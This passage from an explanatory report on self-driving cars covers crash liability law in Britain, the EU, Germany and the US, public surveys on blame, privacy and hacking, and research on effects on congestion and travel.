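| The software misjudged the turn | The fleet's insurer pays | The owner's insurer pays |
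| The fleet or owner skipped a safety-critical update, causing the crash | The fleet's insurer pays | The policy may exclude the claim |
| Somebody carelessly let the car start driving itself in unsuitable conditions, and that alone caused the crash | The fleet's insurer pays | The insurer owes nothing if that person was the owner |

In the second case, the owner's insurer would still have to pay the other driver £60,000, but it could recover that sum from the owner if the policy allowed it. An owner who ignored a critical update might therefore lose £100,000, while a robotaxi passenger who did not know about the update would lose nothing. Section 2 also does not cover damage to the self-driving car itself, so the owner would need separate cover for repairs.

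The Act protects owners better than ordinary compulsory insurance, which covers the people a careless driver hurts but not the driver. It covers "an insured person or any other person", so an owner hurt by the car's mistake can claim on their own policy.

In most of the United States, both people would have a harder time. The passenger could claim against the robotaxi company, which has insurance and a strong interest in settling quietly. If the company refused, the passenger would have to prove negligence or a defect. The owner could claim on any medical cover they had bought, or sue the manufacturer. The other driver might sue the owner for failing to maintain the car or for using it in the wrong conditions. An owner who had done nothing wrong could still have to pay a lawyer or a higher insurance premium.

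### Britain's timetable

The 2018 Act covers compensation, while the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers criminal liability. A "user-in-charge" under the 2024 Act is someone who is in position to take control of a self-driving car but is not controlling it. Under section 47, this person commits no offence because of the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light.

The protection ends if the car asks the person to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the person chose to walk away from the car. Anyone relying on the protection in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so they would need reliable records from the car.

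The 2024 Act also bars owners from sending out a car with nobody in the driving seat unless a licensed operator oversees the journey. Anyone who breaks this rule faces up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car kills someone.

Most of this is not yet in force. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a government guidance document, gives the second half of 2027 as the target for full implementation. Until then, the 2018 Act applies, but only to models the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The guidance confirms that people using permitted passenger services "will not carry any responsibilities for how the vehicle behaves".

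The permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026, but London's first service didn't use it. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September in cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). A licensed driver sits at the wheel and stays legally responsible even while the software drives. At the time, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the driverless permit. The cars still had drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes (2026). A passenger hurt in one of them would have an ordinary claim against a driver.

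### The European Union and Germany

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its first rewrite of product liability rules in almost forty years, counts software as a product in its own right and makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if a defect seems likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. That should help people hurt by driving software they cannot inspect.

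The new rules apply to products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier than in the original text. A car sold before then stays under the old rules no matter when it crashes, unless a substantial modification or update brings it under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Self-driving cars are updated often, so lawyers will probably argue over which updates are substantial.

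Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article on Austria, that the manufacturer also remains liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply security updates, as long as it controls the software. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put its bill before parliament. A directive works through national laws, and a victim generally can't use it directly against a private company, so Austrians injured by defective software may have to wait for the new protection.

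Germany's new product liability law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Car crash victims need this law less in Germany than elsewhere, because the Road Traffic Act already makes a car's keeper, usually its owner, liable for injuries the car causes, whether or not anyone was careless, and the keeper's insurer pays. Since 2021, the Act has also allowed driverless cars in approved areas if a person supervises them remotely. The keeper is liable for injuries these cars cause too, up to €10 million per crash, which is twice the limit for an ordinary car.

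A robotaxi passenger in Germany can claim from the company that keeps the car. A private owner hurt while riding alone has no such claim, because nobody can be liable to themselves, and would have to rely on accident insurance or a claim against the manufacturer.

### American state law

In the United States, state law governs most injury claims, and the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on self-driving cars that would have left injury claims under state law, but the Senate never passed it. House members took up a new version in early 2026.

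States have mostly written rules about permits and insurance, and left courts to decide who is at fault. California requires companies to have $5 million in insurance or equivalent funds before they test or deploy self-driving cars. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

Texas relies more on the companies' word. Its law, SB 2807, took effect in September 2025, and the rules on authorising companies became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to the Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program*. Companies certify for themselves that their cars carry a recording device and can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that they also need at least as much liability insurance as state or federal law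 requires for that type and use of vehicle. A crash victim should therefore have an insurer to claim from, but the insurance requirement doesn't settle what the victim has to prove.

### The verdict against Tesla

The best-known American case involved a car with a human driver. In April 2019 a man in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in a Model S when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

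In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash and the driver responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than repay the victims. Tesla's 33% share implies that the jury valued the total harm at about $130 million (43 / 0.33), which is less than the punitive award.

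The case went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. If the limit were three times Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to $129 million and the total to about $172 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems had stalled in committee that March.

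The verdict is a poor guide to how juries would assign blame in robotaxi crashes. Autopilot needs a driver to watch the road, and the jury divided the blame between the driver and the company. A robotaxi passenger has no such duty, so a jury would have no careless driver in the car to blame. The case does show that a manufacturer can owe a great deal of money even when a driver was clearly at fault.

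### What the law leaves open

Liability is most settled for robotaxi passengers. Under British guidance, they have no responsibility for how the car behaves, and in Germany and the United States an ordinary passenger has never been liable for someone else's driving. It is much less clear how the companies will divide the costs among themselves.

In Britain much depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write. The law firm Shoosmiths, in *Automated Vehicles Act*, calls the 2024 Act "light on detail" and expects several sets of regulations on how to divide liability. A managing director at the insurer AXA told Insurance Times much the same. Another law firm, DWF, stresses in *Clearing the road ahead* the need for time-stamped data showing whether the car was driving itself when it crashed. Without that data, the insurer can't tell whether the claim is against the software or the person.

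Courts have also hardly begun to decide when driving software is defective. They might compare it with a careful human driver, or with the best software another company sells. The choice matters because a car that crashes far less often than people do may still make a mistake that no sober person would, and a victim's lawyer would focus on that mistake rather than the car's overall record.

### Whether liability puts people off

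Surveys show that liability worries many people, but they seldom show whether it changes what people do. Thomas, McCrudden and colleagues (2020), in *Perception of autonomous vehicles by the modern society*, surveyed 229 people online and found liability among their greatest concerns, along with crashes and the purchase price. People without a degree worried about it more. A Harris Poll of 1,052 American adults for Emerging Tech Brew (2021) found that 75% wanted more clarification on liability, but many of them may have been happy to ride without it.

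YouGov's 40% is also hard to interpret. YouGov asked about taking a driverless taxi instead of one with a human driver, and the passenger wouldn't have to pay for a crash in either. Some respondents may have feared a long dispute over compensation. Others may have been thinking of themselves as pedestrians, or may have agreed that the law is confusing.

Choice studies come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In *Eliciting preferences for adoption of fully automated vehicles using best-worst analysis*, Shabanpour, Golshani and colleagues (2018) described self-driving cars and asked people to pick the most and least attractive feature of each, so that they couldn't call everything important. The purchase price had one of the largest effects on a car's appeal, as did policies such as freeing the "driver" from liability for accidents and giving self-driving cars their own lanes.

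That result concerns buying a car, and an owner could face a claim after a crash. It suggests that a clear promise to take over the owner's liability could help sell private cars, though buyers would also want to check its detailed terms. There is no reason to expect the same promise to attract many robotaxi passengers, because they don't carry the liability.

### Demand for regulation

Americans are much more united in wanting rules for driverless cars than in worrying about liability. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 71% wanted more regulation of the cars, including 49% who wanted much more. Only 6% wanted less. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% wanted much more regulation, compared with 30% of those under 30. The poll didn't describe the existing rules, so the answers reflect feelings about the cars more than opinions of any particular law.

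FOX 4 reported in June 2026 that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want more accountability from the companies. The poll covered Austin, Dallas and Houston, where robotaxis already run. Between 80% and 83% of respondents wanted companies to report every collision to the government, and between 72% and 79% wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. Only 36% in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered the cars safe. FOX 4 did not report how many respondents supported self-driving vehicles in general, so that part of its headline is hard to assess.

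Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US), which ran the poll, campaigns for stricter rules. In the same poll, 73% of respondents in Austin, 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas thought Tesla should not be operating its robotaxis. SAVE-US counts at least 14 reported crashes in 800,000 miles for Tesla's service, but this raw count can't be compared with police reports of human drivers' crashes.

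AI Online reported a safety group's survey in which 78% of respondents wanted companies to report crashes to the federal government. They made up 93% of those who took a side, so only about 6% of all respondents were opposed. A campaign group's questions can push people towards its own position, but other polls found similar demands. RABA Research's *RABA Texas Survey* (2023) found that 80% of Texans supported requiring a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles on the state's highways. That requirement would rule out driverless robotaxis on those highways, so some of the demand for regulation is really opposition to driverless cars.

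People are divided over whether one party should take all the responsibility. In the RABA survey, 53% said the owner of the operating company and the owner of the software should share responsibility, while 42% chose a single party, including 12% who chose the software's owner. A national poll by SAVE-US found that 70% thought manufacturers, not drivers, should be liable "when their systems cause crashes". Respondents to that question did not have to decide what caused the crash, which is usually what the two sides dispute.

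### Whom people blame

People judge differently when a human and a machine both make mistakes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, had people read about cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one who drove and one who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine.

When only one driver, human or machine, made a mistake, people blamed that driver more. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient on faulty software in cars with shared control, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than leaving courts to set the standard.

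The Benavides jury fits this pattern, since it put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, but one verdict isn't enough to confirm it. In Batur and Pendyala's survey for the University of Texas at Austin, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take control of a self-driving car if something went wrong. This control may make them feel safer, but it also gives other people a reason to blame them for not using it. Britain's protection for the user-in-charge partly addresses this problem by ruling out prosecution for the car's driving unless the person ignored a request to take over.

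The bias may be reversed for robotaxis, which have no human driver to share the blame. *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on crashes in which somebody else was at fault. People judged the maker of a self-driving car more liable than the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The self-driving car stood out, so people found it easier to imagine how it might have avoided the collision.

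The Cruise crash in San Francisco isn't a clear example of this, because the company deserved part of the blame. A human driver hit the pedestrian first, but Cruise's car then dragged her.

Insurance claims suggest that the bias hasn't been very expensive so far. In Swiss Re's larger study of Waymo, injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers. If people regularly made Waymo pay for crashes that others had caused, its claim rate should be higher. However, lawsuits over serious injuries can take years, and while insurers who settle claims are used to working out fault, a jury might react more like the people in the experiments.

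### What blame could cost a manufacturer

Even a very safe car moves costs onto the company that makes it. Human drivers and their insurers now pay for most crashes, so a carmaker that accepts liability takes on a bill it never had before. Suppose an average injury crash costs $200,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. Waymo's cars have 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, so a company with the same record that paid for every one would spend

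0.71 × $200,000 = $142,000 per million miles, or about 14 cents a mile

If a self-driving car were at fault in a quarter of its crashes, again as an illustration, paying for only those would cost about 3.6 cents a mile. If it were also blamed for other people's mistakes and had to pay for every crash, the cost would be four times as high, or about 14 cents a mile. That is still well below the cost for human drivers in the same cities, who have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles. If they were at fault in half of those, their insurers would pay about 39 cents a mile.

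A robotaxi company can cover crash claims by adding a few cents a mile to its fares, but a carmaker sells the car once and has to estimate future claims when it sets the price. For a car that covers 13,000 miles a year for 15 years, claims of 3.6 cents a mile would come to about $7,000, and claims of 14 cents a mile to about $28,000. Buyers would notice either sum in the price, so a cautious company might prefer to keep selling Level 2 systems, which leave the driver responsible for watching the road.

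Very large awards are harder to plan for than ordinary claims. A single verdict the size of the one against Tesla would cost Waymo 90 cents for every mile of the 270 million its cars had driven by June 2026. Companies can insure against some of that cost, but many American states don't allow insurance to cover punitive damages. A manufacturer that fears such a verdict may hold back a car that would prevent injuries, or sell it only in states that limit jury awards.

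## Data collection, cameras and hacking

Insurers and courts want self-driving cars to keep good records, because those records show who or what was driving when a car crashed. The cars also film the street, often film their passengers, and store where those passengers went. Some people worry that a company or the police will track them, and others that somebody will watch them in the cabin. The fear that hackers will take over the car is about physical safety rather than privacy. Few people trust the companies with their data, but there is little evidence that a lack of trust alone stops people from riding.

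### What the cars record

A car without a driver has to sense its surroundings constantly, using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The sensor set Waymo announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and outside microphones that can pick up a siren. Robotaxis also have cameras in the cabin, which let the company check whether a passenger is ill or has left a bag behind. As of 2025, Waymo said it switched on the cabin microphones only when a passenger was in contact with its support staff.

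| Data | Main use | Whom it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Images and laser scans of the street | Driving and improving the software | People, homes and number plates nearby |
| Cabin video | Checking on passengers and the car | Everyone in the car |
| Cabin sound | Calls to support staff | Everyone in the car |
| Pick-up point, route and destination | Running the trip and charging for it | The account holder |
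| Name, phone number and payment details | Managing the account | The account holder |
| Speed, braking and whether the software was driving | Investigating crashes | The owner or passenger |

Much of this data collection also happens with human drivers. Anyone who orders an ordinary Uber gives the company their name, card details and destination, and many drivers have a dashboard camera. New cars with human drivers collect data too. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling data on drivers' locations and driving habits without proper consent, and proposed a five-year ban on sharing such data with consumer reporting agencies. Avoiding robotaxis may therefore do little to protect the privacy of someone who drives a recent car or orders rides through an app.

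Axios' *Watch out for self-driving cars* (2019) pointed out that companies keep images of a car's surroundings to improve their software, so they may store pictures of anyone nearby. It was unclear at the time who else might see those images. Passengers can read the privacy policy and choose not to ride, but pedestrians can't opt out of being filmed, so this worry has more to do with allowing the cars on the road than with riding in them.

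### Who can get the recordings

The company that runs the car has the easiest access to its data, and passengers depend on a privacy policy that the company can rewrite. In April 2025 a researcher found an unpublished version of Waymo's policy, which suggested that the company might use cabin video linked to riders' identities to train generative AI. Waymo replied that the text was a placeholder and that it had no plans to use the data for targeted advertising. The draft doesn't prove that Waymo trained AI on the video.

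Police can also obtain recordings. The same month, Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo car while looking for a human driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. Waymo says it gives police data only in response to a valid legal request, such as a warrant. San Francisco police had already described the cars as a possible source of leads in a training document that became public in 2022.

Police have long asked shops and homeowners for video, and most people would probably be glad if a robotaxi's cameras helped catch a hit-and-run driver. But a robotaxi company has cameras moving throughout a city, so a single request could cover many streets. Even if each request is reasonable, the overall effect may be to make it harder to cross town without being recorded.

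Rezaei and Caulfield (2020), in *Examining public acceptance of autonomous mobility*, cite a warning that sensor data could count against a car's owner after an accident, even though the owner was no longer driving. The same data could also clear an owner who was wrongly blamed.

### Reactions to being tracked

People object more to some uses of the recordings than to the recording itself. Bloom, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Self-driving cars and data collection*, surveyed roughly 300 people on how they felt about networks of self-driving cars that capture and share data. Respondents were least comfortable with secondary uses, such as identifying people or tracking them and their vehicles. Just over half said they would spend more than five minutes online to opt out of the collection of data that could identify them. But five minutes is not long, and some who said this might not actually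 do it.

The London Assembly's *YouGov survey finds opposition to the introduction of autonomous passenger vehicles (APVs)* (2026) reports that only 17% of 1,053 London residents had at least a fair amount of trust in how the companies running the vehicles would handle personal data. YouGov surveyed them in June 2026, before Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in the city. The published summary doesn't give the same figure for other companies, such as phone makers or banks, so the low trust may partly reflect a general distrust of business.

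Yet 29% of the same Londoners said they would be likely to use the cars. Even if everyone who trusted the companies with data was also a likely user, the remaining likely users would make up

29% − 17% = 12% of Londoners

or about two in five of all likely users (12 / 29 = 41%). At least that many would probably ride without much trust in how the company handles their data. The most common concerns about using the cars were unexpected situations (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%).

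The Irish survey by Rezaei and Caulfield provides more detail on objections to recording. In January 2019 a research company emailed its panel members, offering a chance to win a prize, and 475 people gave usable answers. Two-thirds (67%) hadn't known that self-driving cars might record travel data, so many were giving an opinion on something they had only just heard about.

Nearly half (47%) were extremely concerned about the privacy of their travel data, but only 33% thought the cars should not record it. Another 37% were undecided, and 30% were in favour of recording it.

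| Concern about privacy | Against recording | Undecided | In favour of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all concerned | 24% | 36% | 40% |
| Somewhat concerned | 19% | 52% | 30% |
| Extremely concerned | 46% | 30% | 24% |

Almost a quarter of the most concerned people still wanted the cars to record travel data. Perhaps they thought the data would be useful after a crash, or would accept recording if they approved of who received it. When asked who should have access, 44% chose transport authorities, 41% insurers and 37% car manufacturers (respondents could choose more than one). A few wrote in that only the owner should have access, or that police should have it only after an accident.

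The paper's published results don't establish its summary's claim that concern about recording had an "extreme and negative impact on interest" in self-driving cars. The model that includes recording predicts how safe people would feel in a car without a steering wheel, not how interested they are in self-driving cars. In that model, each step towards agreeing that cars should record data multiplied the odds of feeling extremely safe, rather than not at all safe, by 1.9.

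In the group used for the model, 56 people felt extremely safe at the thought of such a car and 282 did not feel safe at all, a ratio of about 20 to 100. Multiplying those odds by 1.9 gives about 38 to 100. The difference is sizeable, but it may only mean that people who trust the technology accept both the missing steering wheel and the recording.

Rezaei and Caulfield also modelled willingness to buy a self-driving car, starting with five possible predictors, none of which concerned privacy. The three that remained in the final model were willingness to buy if cost were no issue, interest in driving one, and the belief that the cars are safer than human drivers. The survey therefore shows that many people dislike having their travel recorded, but not that this makes them less willing to buy.

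### Privacy from a driver and privacy from a company

More Americans think driverless taxis improve privacy than think they reduce it. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 26% named "more privacy" as an advantage over a taxi with a human driver, and 15% named "less privacy" as a disadvantage. Less privacy ranked eighth of the ten disadvantages listed, just ahead of overly cautious driving.

The two answers can both be right. Without a driver, passengers can argue on the phone or cry without a stranger listening. About a third of respondents (34%) also counted having no social interaction as an advantage. But the company may have a camera in the cabin. A taxi driver may soon forget most of an overheard conversation, whereas the company can keep a recording, search it or share it. YouGov let people choose as many answers as they liked, so the same person could be glad to lose the driver and uneasy about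 the camera.

Cabin cameras may attract some passengers. Los Angeles residents were slightly more likely to call robotaxis safe from harassment than to call rides with a human driver safe from it. The cameras could be one reason, but residents weren't asked about them in the survey.

The table compares the share of each group who ticked "less privacy" with the share who would definitely or probably ride in a driverless car.

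| Group | Less privacy | More privacy | Would ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 23% | 28% | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 7% | 21% | 18% |
| Men | 20% | 28% | 42% |
| Women | 11% | 23% | 22% |
| Income below $50,000 | 13% | 19% | 29% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 22% | 38% | 39% |
| Northeast | 13% | 19% | 26% |
| West | 22% | 31% | 40% |

In every pair, the group more worried about losing privacy is also more willing to ride. If privacy were a major reason for refusing, the more worried group would probably be less willing. People who can imagine taking a robotaxi may think harder about the trip, including who might be watching, while those who expect the car to crash have less reason to think about the cameras.

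Party affiliation doesn't fit the pattern. Independents were more likely than Republicans to name less privacy as a concern (22% against 9%) and less likely to want a ride (28% against 37%). Comparisons between groups also can't show whether the same people hold both views. The young people who worry about privacy might be the ones who refuse to ride, and YouGov did not publish how people who named privacy answered the question about riding.

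Lee and Hess (2022), in *Public concerns and connected and automated vehicles*, found that Hispanic Americans tended to worry more about privacy than others did, while women worried more about safety than men. YouGov's poll shows no clear ethnic difference, with 17% of Hispanic and 16% of white respondents citing reduced privacy. The poll had only 167 Hispanic respondents and asked about taxis rather than self-driving cars in general, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding.

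### Hackers taking control

Lee and Hess treat data security, which concerns hacking, as separate from privacy, which concerns the information that cars collect about trips and pedestrians. Hacking can mean copying trip histories from a company's database, which reveals where people went but gives no control over the brakes, or taking over the brakes, which a hacker may do without any interest in people's trips.

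Attackers can take over a car's controls. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely cut power to the wheels of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the weakness. The Jeep had a human driver, so the danger is not limited to self-driving cars.

If a robotaxi is hacked, its passenger may have no way to steer or brake. Because a company's cars share software, an attacker who found a serious weakness, or got into the system that sends out updates, might be able to affect many cars at once. The company can also use the update system to repair its whole fleet quickly, as Waymo did in its recalls.

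Waymo's crash record provides little evidence about the danger of hacking. A low crash rate shows that the software handles ordinary traffic well, but an attacker would look for the situation it handles worst. People could therefore accept all of Waymo's crash figures and still fear hackers without contradicting themselves.

Older surveys suggest that many people worry about hacking. Rezaei and Caulfield describe two that appeared by 2015, before most people could have seen a car with nobody in the driving seat. Howard and Dai surveyed 107 people in Berkeley, California, and found that their greatest concern was losing control of the car through a security breach. Kyriakidis and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 people and found that hacking and the misuse of vehicles were among their leading worries.

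Recent polls do not clearly show whether fear of hacking has grown. YouGov's list of disadvantages did not include hacking, so people worried about it may have chosen "technical malfunctions" instead. The 39% of Londoners concerned about system or technical failure may also include some people worried about hacking. If so, the figures for technical faults include some fear of hacking, and privacy figures such as the 15% omit it.

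Concerns about being recorded and concerns about hacking need different remedies. Deleting cabin video after a day would help a passenger who dislikes being watched, but it wouldn't stop a hacker from taking control of the steering. Better security for the car's controls would make that harder, but the company could still use the video.

### How worry about privacy might affect use

Researchers have proposed that privacy worries reduce use by making people trust the car less. *The roles of initial trust and perceived risk in public’s acceptance* tested this for Level 3 cars, using a model in which trust improves people's attitude to the cars and a better attitude raises their intention to use them.

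An indirect effect is the product of its links, so one link close to zero makes the whole effect tiny. Suppose the links from trust to attitude and from attitude to intention were 0.6 and 0.5. A link of −0.05 between privacy risk and trust would give an effect of −0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.015, so even a large rise in worry about privacy would barely change intention.

The study found that trust rose with usefulness and fell with safety risk. According to Sun and colleagues, it found no significant link between privacy risk and trust. The study interpreted this to mean that privacy mattered relatively little to Chinese respondents.

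Sun and colleagues suggest that the sample may also have affected the result. They approached people in public car parks, and nearly half drove less than once a week. With only 216 people, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

Other work has given mixed results. Sun and colleagues cite a study of self-driving school buses in which adults who worried more about privacy trusted the buses less, but children's answers showed no such link. *Balancing Privacy and Acceptance*, on driverless taxis, found that people more concerned about privacy were less accepting of them, but that the link was weaker among those familiar with technology. In Sun and colleagues' own survey, privacy worries were more clearly linked to trust among people who worked in the industry. Familiarity with technology may make people feel more able to protect themselves, while working in the industry shows them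 how much data the cars collect.

That explanation fits the results of an experiment by Sun and colleagues, who described one company that protected its data and another that had lost its data to hackers. Non-professionals rated the privacy risk at 2.00 out of 5 for the first company and 4.31 for the second. Professionals rated it at 4.14 and 4.41, so they saw a high privacy risk even at the company with good safeguards.

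Sun and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in trust went through worry about privacy. Each extra point of worry went with 0.52 points less trust. For the two groups, this gives

non-professionals: (4.31 − 2.00) × −0.52 = −1.20 points of trust

professionals: (4.41 − 4.14) × −0.52 = −0.14 points of trust

Non-professionals' trust fell by 2.32 points in total, so privacy worry accounts for about half of the drop. The rest may come from doubts about the second company's competence. This split is only an estimate, because the experiment changed the description of the company and did not directly change how worried people were.

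### Whether privacy keeps people from riding

In studies of people's intention to use self-driving cars, other beliefs generally matter more than privacy. Gopinath and Narayanamurthy combined 65 studies with 37,076 participants and identified usefulness, attitude, trust, safety, enjoyment and social influence as the critical factors. Privacy wasn't among them, although some of its effect could be included in trust.

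For a thesis on privacy and cyber security, Liu surveyed 1,162 people in Britain and China about connected self-driving cars. Usefulness and ease of use were the strongest predictors of intention to use the cars. In interviews for the thesis, people discussing privacy and security also talked about safety, responsibility, legislation and trust, which suggests that they separate these subjects less than a questionnaire does.

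Privacy is also a less common worry than safety. Abbasi (2024) cites an American survey in which more than 80% of respondents were concerned about safety and 33% about privacy. Privacy concerns could still deter many of that 33%, but in the regression on trust, privacy was not clearly associated with trust once safety was held fixed.

Huang and Qian's choice experiment on data ownership, storage and protection is the best evidence that privacy can affect a decision. However, privacy concerns could lead customers to choose a rival carmaker with better data protection without putting them off self-driving cars altogether.

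These studies rely on what people say they would do. A robotaxi company could learn more by letting a random group of passengers switch off cabin recording, then comparing how often they and other passengers ride. If the group rode no more than the others, cabin video would probably not be what keeps existing customers from riding more. The company would also need to make the offer to people who have never ridden, because some may have decided against opening an account because of the cameras.

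Until such evidence exists, it seems that privacy makes many people uneasy but does little to explain most refusals to ride. A large data leak or a successful attack on a moving car could change that quickly, though an attack would probably make people fear mainly for their safety.

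## Expected effects on congestion, parking and emissions

Any extra traffic from self-driving cars would also affect people who never ride in one. Americans are about evenly split on whether the cars will ease or worsen congestion, and are somewhat more hopeful about the environment. Nobody can settle either question yet, because both depend on how much more people would travel and how far the cars would drive empty.

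### What people expect

In May 2026 YouGov asked Americans whether driverless cars would have "more of a positive or negative effect" on traffic congestion and the environment. For congestion, 25% said positive, 28% negative and 32% neither, and 16% weren't sure. Men were more hopeful about congestion (33% positive, 22% negative) than women (17% positive, 33% negative). For the environment, 26% said positive and 18% negative, while 57% had no view either way.

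For *Public Opinion about Self-Driving Vehicles*, Schoettle and Sivak (2014) asked similar questions of 501 to 610 people in each of six countries. The table shows the share who thought each benefit was very or somewhat likely with completely self-driving cars.

| Country | Less congestion | Shorter travel time | Lower emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 46% | 64% |
| Britain | 47% | 39% | 67% |
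| Australia | 48% | 45% | 62% |
| Japan | 56% | 42% | 57% |
| China | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| India | 72% | 74% | 83% |

Schoettle and Sivak's 2014 survey offered no neutral answer, which helps explain why its American figures look much more optimistic than YouGov's. Among the Americans who took a side in YouGov's 2026 survey, 47% expected a positive effect on congestion (25 / 53) and 59% on the environment (26 / 44), close to the 50% and 64% of 2014. The questions also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that opinion has stayed the same.

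Neither survey asked about parking, but property developers expect to need less of it. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) describes new buildings in Cincinnati and Denver whose garages the owners could later turn into homes or shops. One firm advised property investors that a 50% fall in parking demand over 30 years was a reasonable outlook.

### Why traffic could get better or worse

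Human drivers cause some congestion by braking late, pulling away slowly and crashing. Self-driving cars that react faster could follow each other more closely, so more of them would fit on the same road. But travel would also become more pleasant, so people would probably travel more.

*Help or hindrance?* (Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby, 2016) reviews the research on these effects and estimates how large each could be if nearly every vehicle were automated. The table gives its main estimates for passenger cars, and the first two rows also apply to trucks.

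| Change | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| No more congestion | 2% less energy per mile at the time, about 4% less by 2050 |
| Gentler driving, and driving in close convoys | 5 to 20% less energy per mile from each |
| Less tiresome travel and cheaper insurance | 4 to 60% more travel |
| Travel by people who now drive little or not at all | 2 to 10% more travel |
| Paying by the trip instead of owning a car | Up to 20% less travel, or no change if empty driving cancels the saving |

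The biggest range comes from the value of people's time. Wadud and colleagues put the full cost of driving a car at 71.9 US cents per kilometre, of which 31.1 cents was the driver's time. If people could work or doze on the way, that part might fall by half, to about 15.6 cents, and the full cost to 56.4 cents. They estimate the effect on travel with

new distance = old distance × (new cost / old cost)^elasticity

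The elasticity measures how strongly people respond to cost. American government estimates run from −1 to −2, so a person who used to drive 100 kilometres would now travel

100 × (56.4 / 71.9)^−1 = 127 kilometres

or, with the stronger response,

100 × (56.4 / 71.9)^−2 = 163 kilometres

These elasticities come from fairly small changes in cost, so they may not hold for one this large.

The disadvantages could also arrive before the benefits. Wadud and colleagues think congestion would ease only once automated cars were fairly common, because a car can't safely follow an unpredictable human driver closely. But each owner can start taking longer trips as soon as they get the car. Smart Cities Dive mentions a 2017 British government study which found that self-driving cars would increase congestion in the short term. Cautious driving might be one reason. In Mission Local's *Autonomous vehicles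 threaten to worsen congestion, experts say* (2023), researcher William Riggs praised the cars for obeying the law and going slowly, but their full stops at every stop sign annoyed some drivers behind them.

### Households with a chauffeur

People can only guess how they would use a self-driving car of their own. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) approximated the experience by giving 43 households in the Sacramento area a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. The chauffeur drove the household's own car, and would run errands or take the car home without passengers if asked. Households paid for fuel, tolls and parking as usual, but not for the chauffeur. The chauffeur period lasted one week for 34 households and two weeks for the other nine. Phone apps and trackers in the cars recorded the households' travel during that period and in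 the weeks before and after.

| Households | Change in miles driven | Without empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| All | +60% | +33% |
| Elderly people | +121% | +101% |
| Families with children | +18% | −10% |
| Those who had driven under 127 miles a week | +137% | +110% |
| Those who had driven over 243 miles a week | +27% | +5% |

According to the study's summary, over half of the extra miles came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car. In the detailed results, the share is 47.5%, and it exceeds half only if trips carrying just friends, relatives or the household's children are included. Most of the chauffeur-only miles came from fetching people or sending the car home, often because parking in downtown Sacramento was scarce and expensive. Public transport trips fell by about 70%.

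Some of the extra travel helped people a lot, and a policy that prevented all the extra miles would prevent this travel too. One participant, who could not drive because of a disability, had relied entirely on public transport. The chauffeur cut this person's one-hour commute in half, and travel for social activities grew from 74 miles a week to 156.

The 60% figure could be too high or too low. It may be too high because some households took advantage of the temporary service. One sent the chauffeur on a 120-mile round trip to deliver a package, and about a third said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week. Leaving out trips of more than 25 miles cuts the increase to 47%. The figure may be too low because 70% said they would have used a real self-driving car more, and about half said the chauffeur's presence made them or their passengers uncomfortable. One participant cancelled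 a late-night trip because the chauffeur had to start early the next morning.

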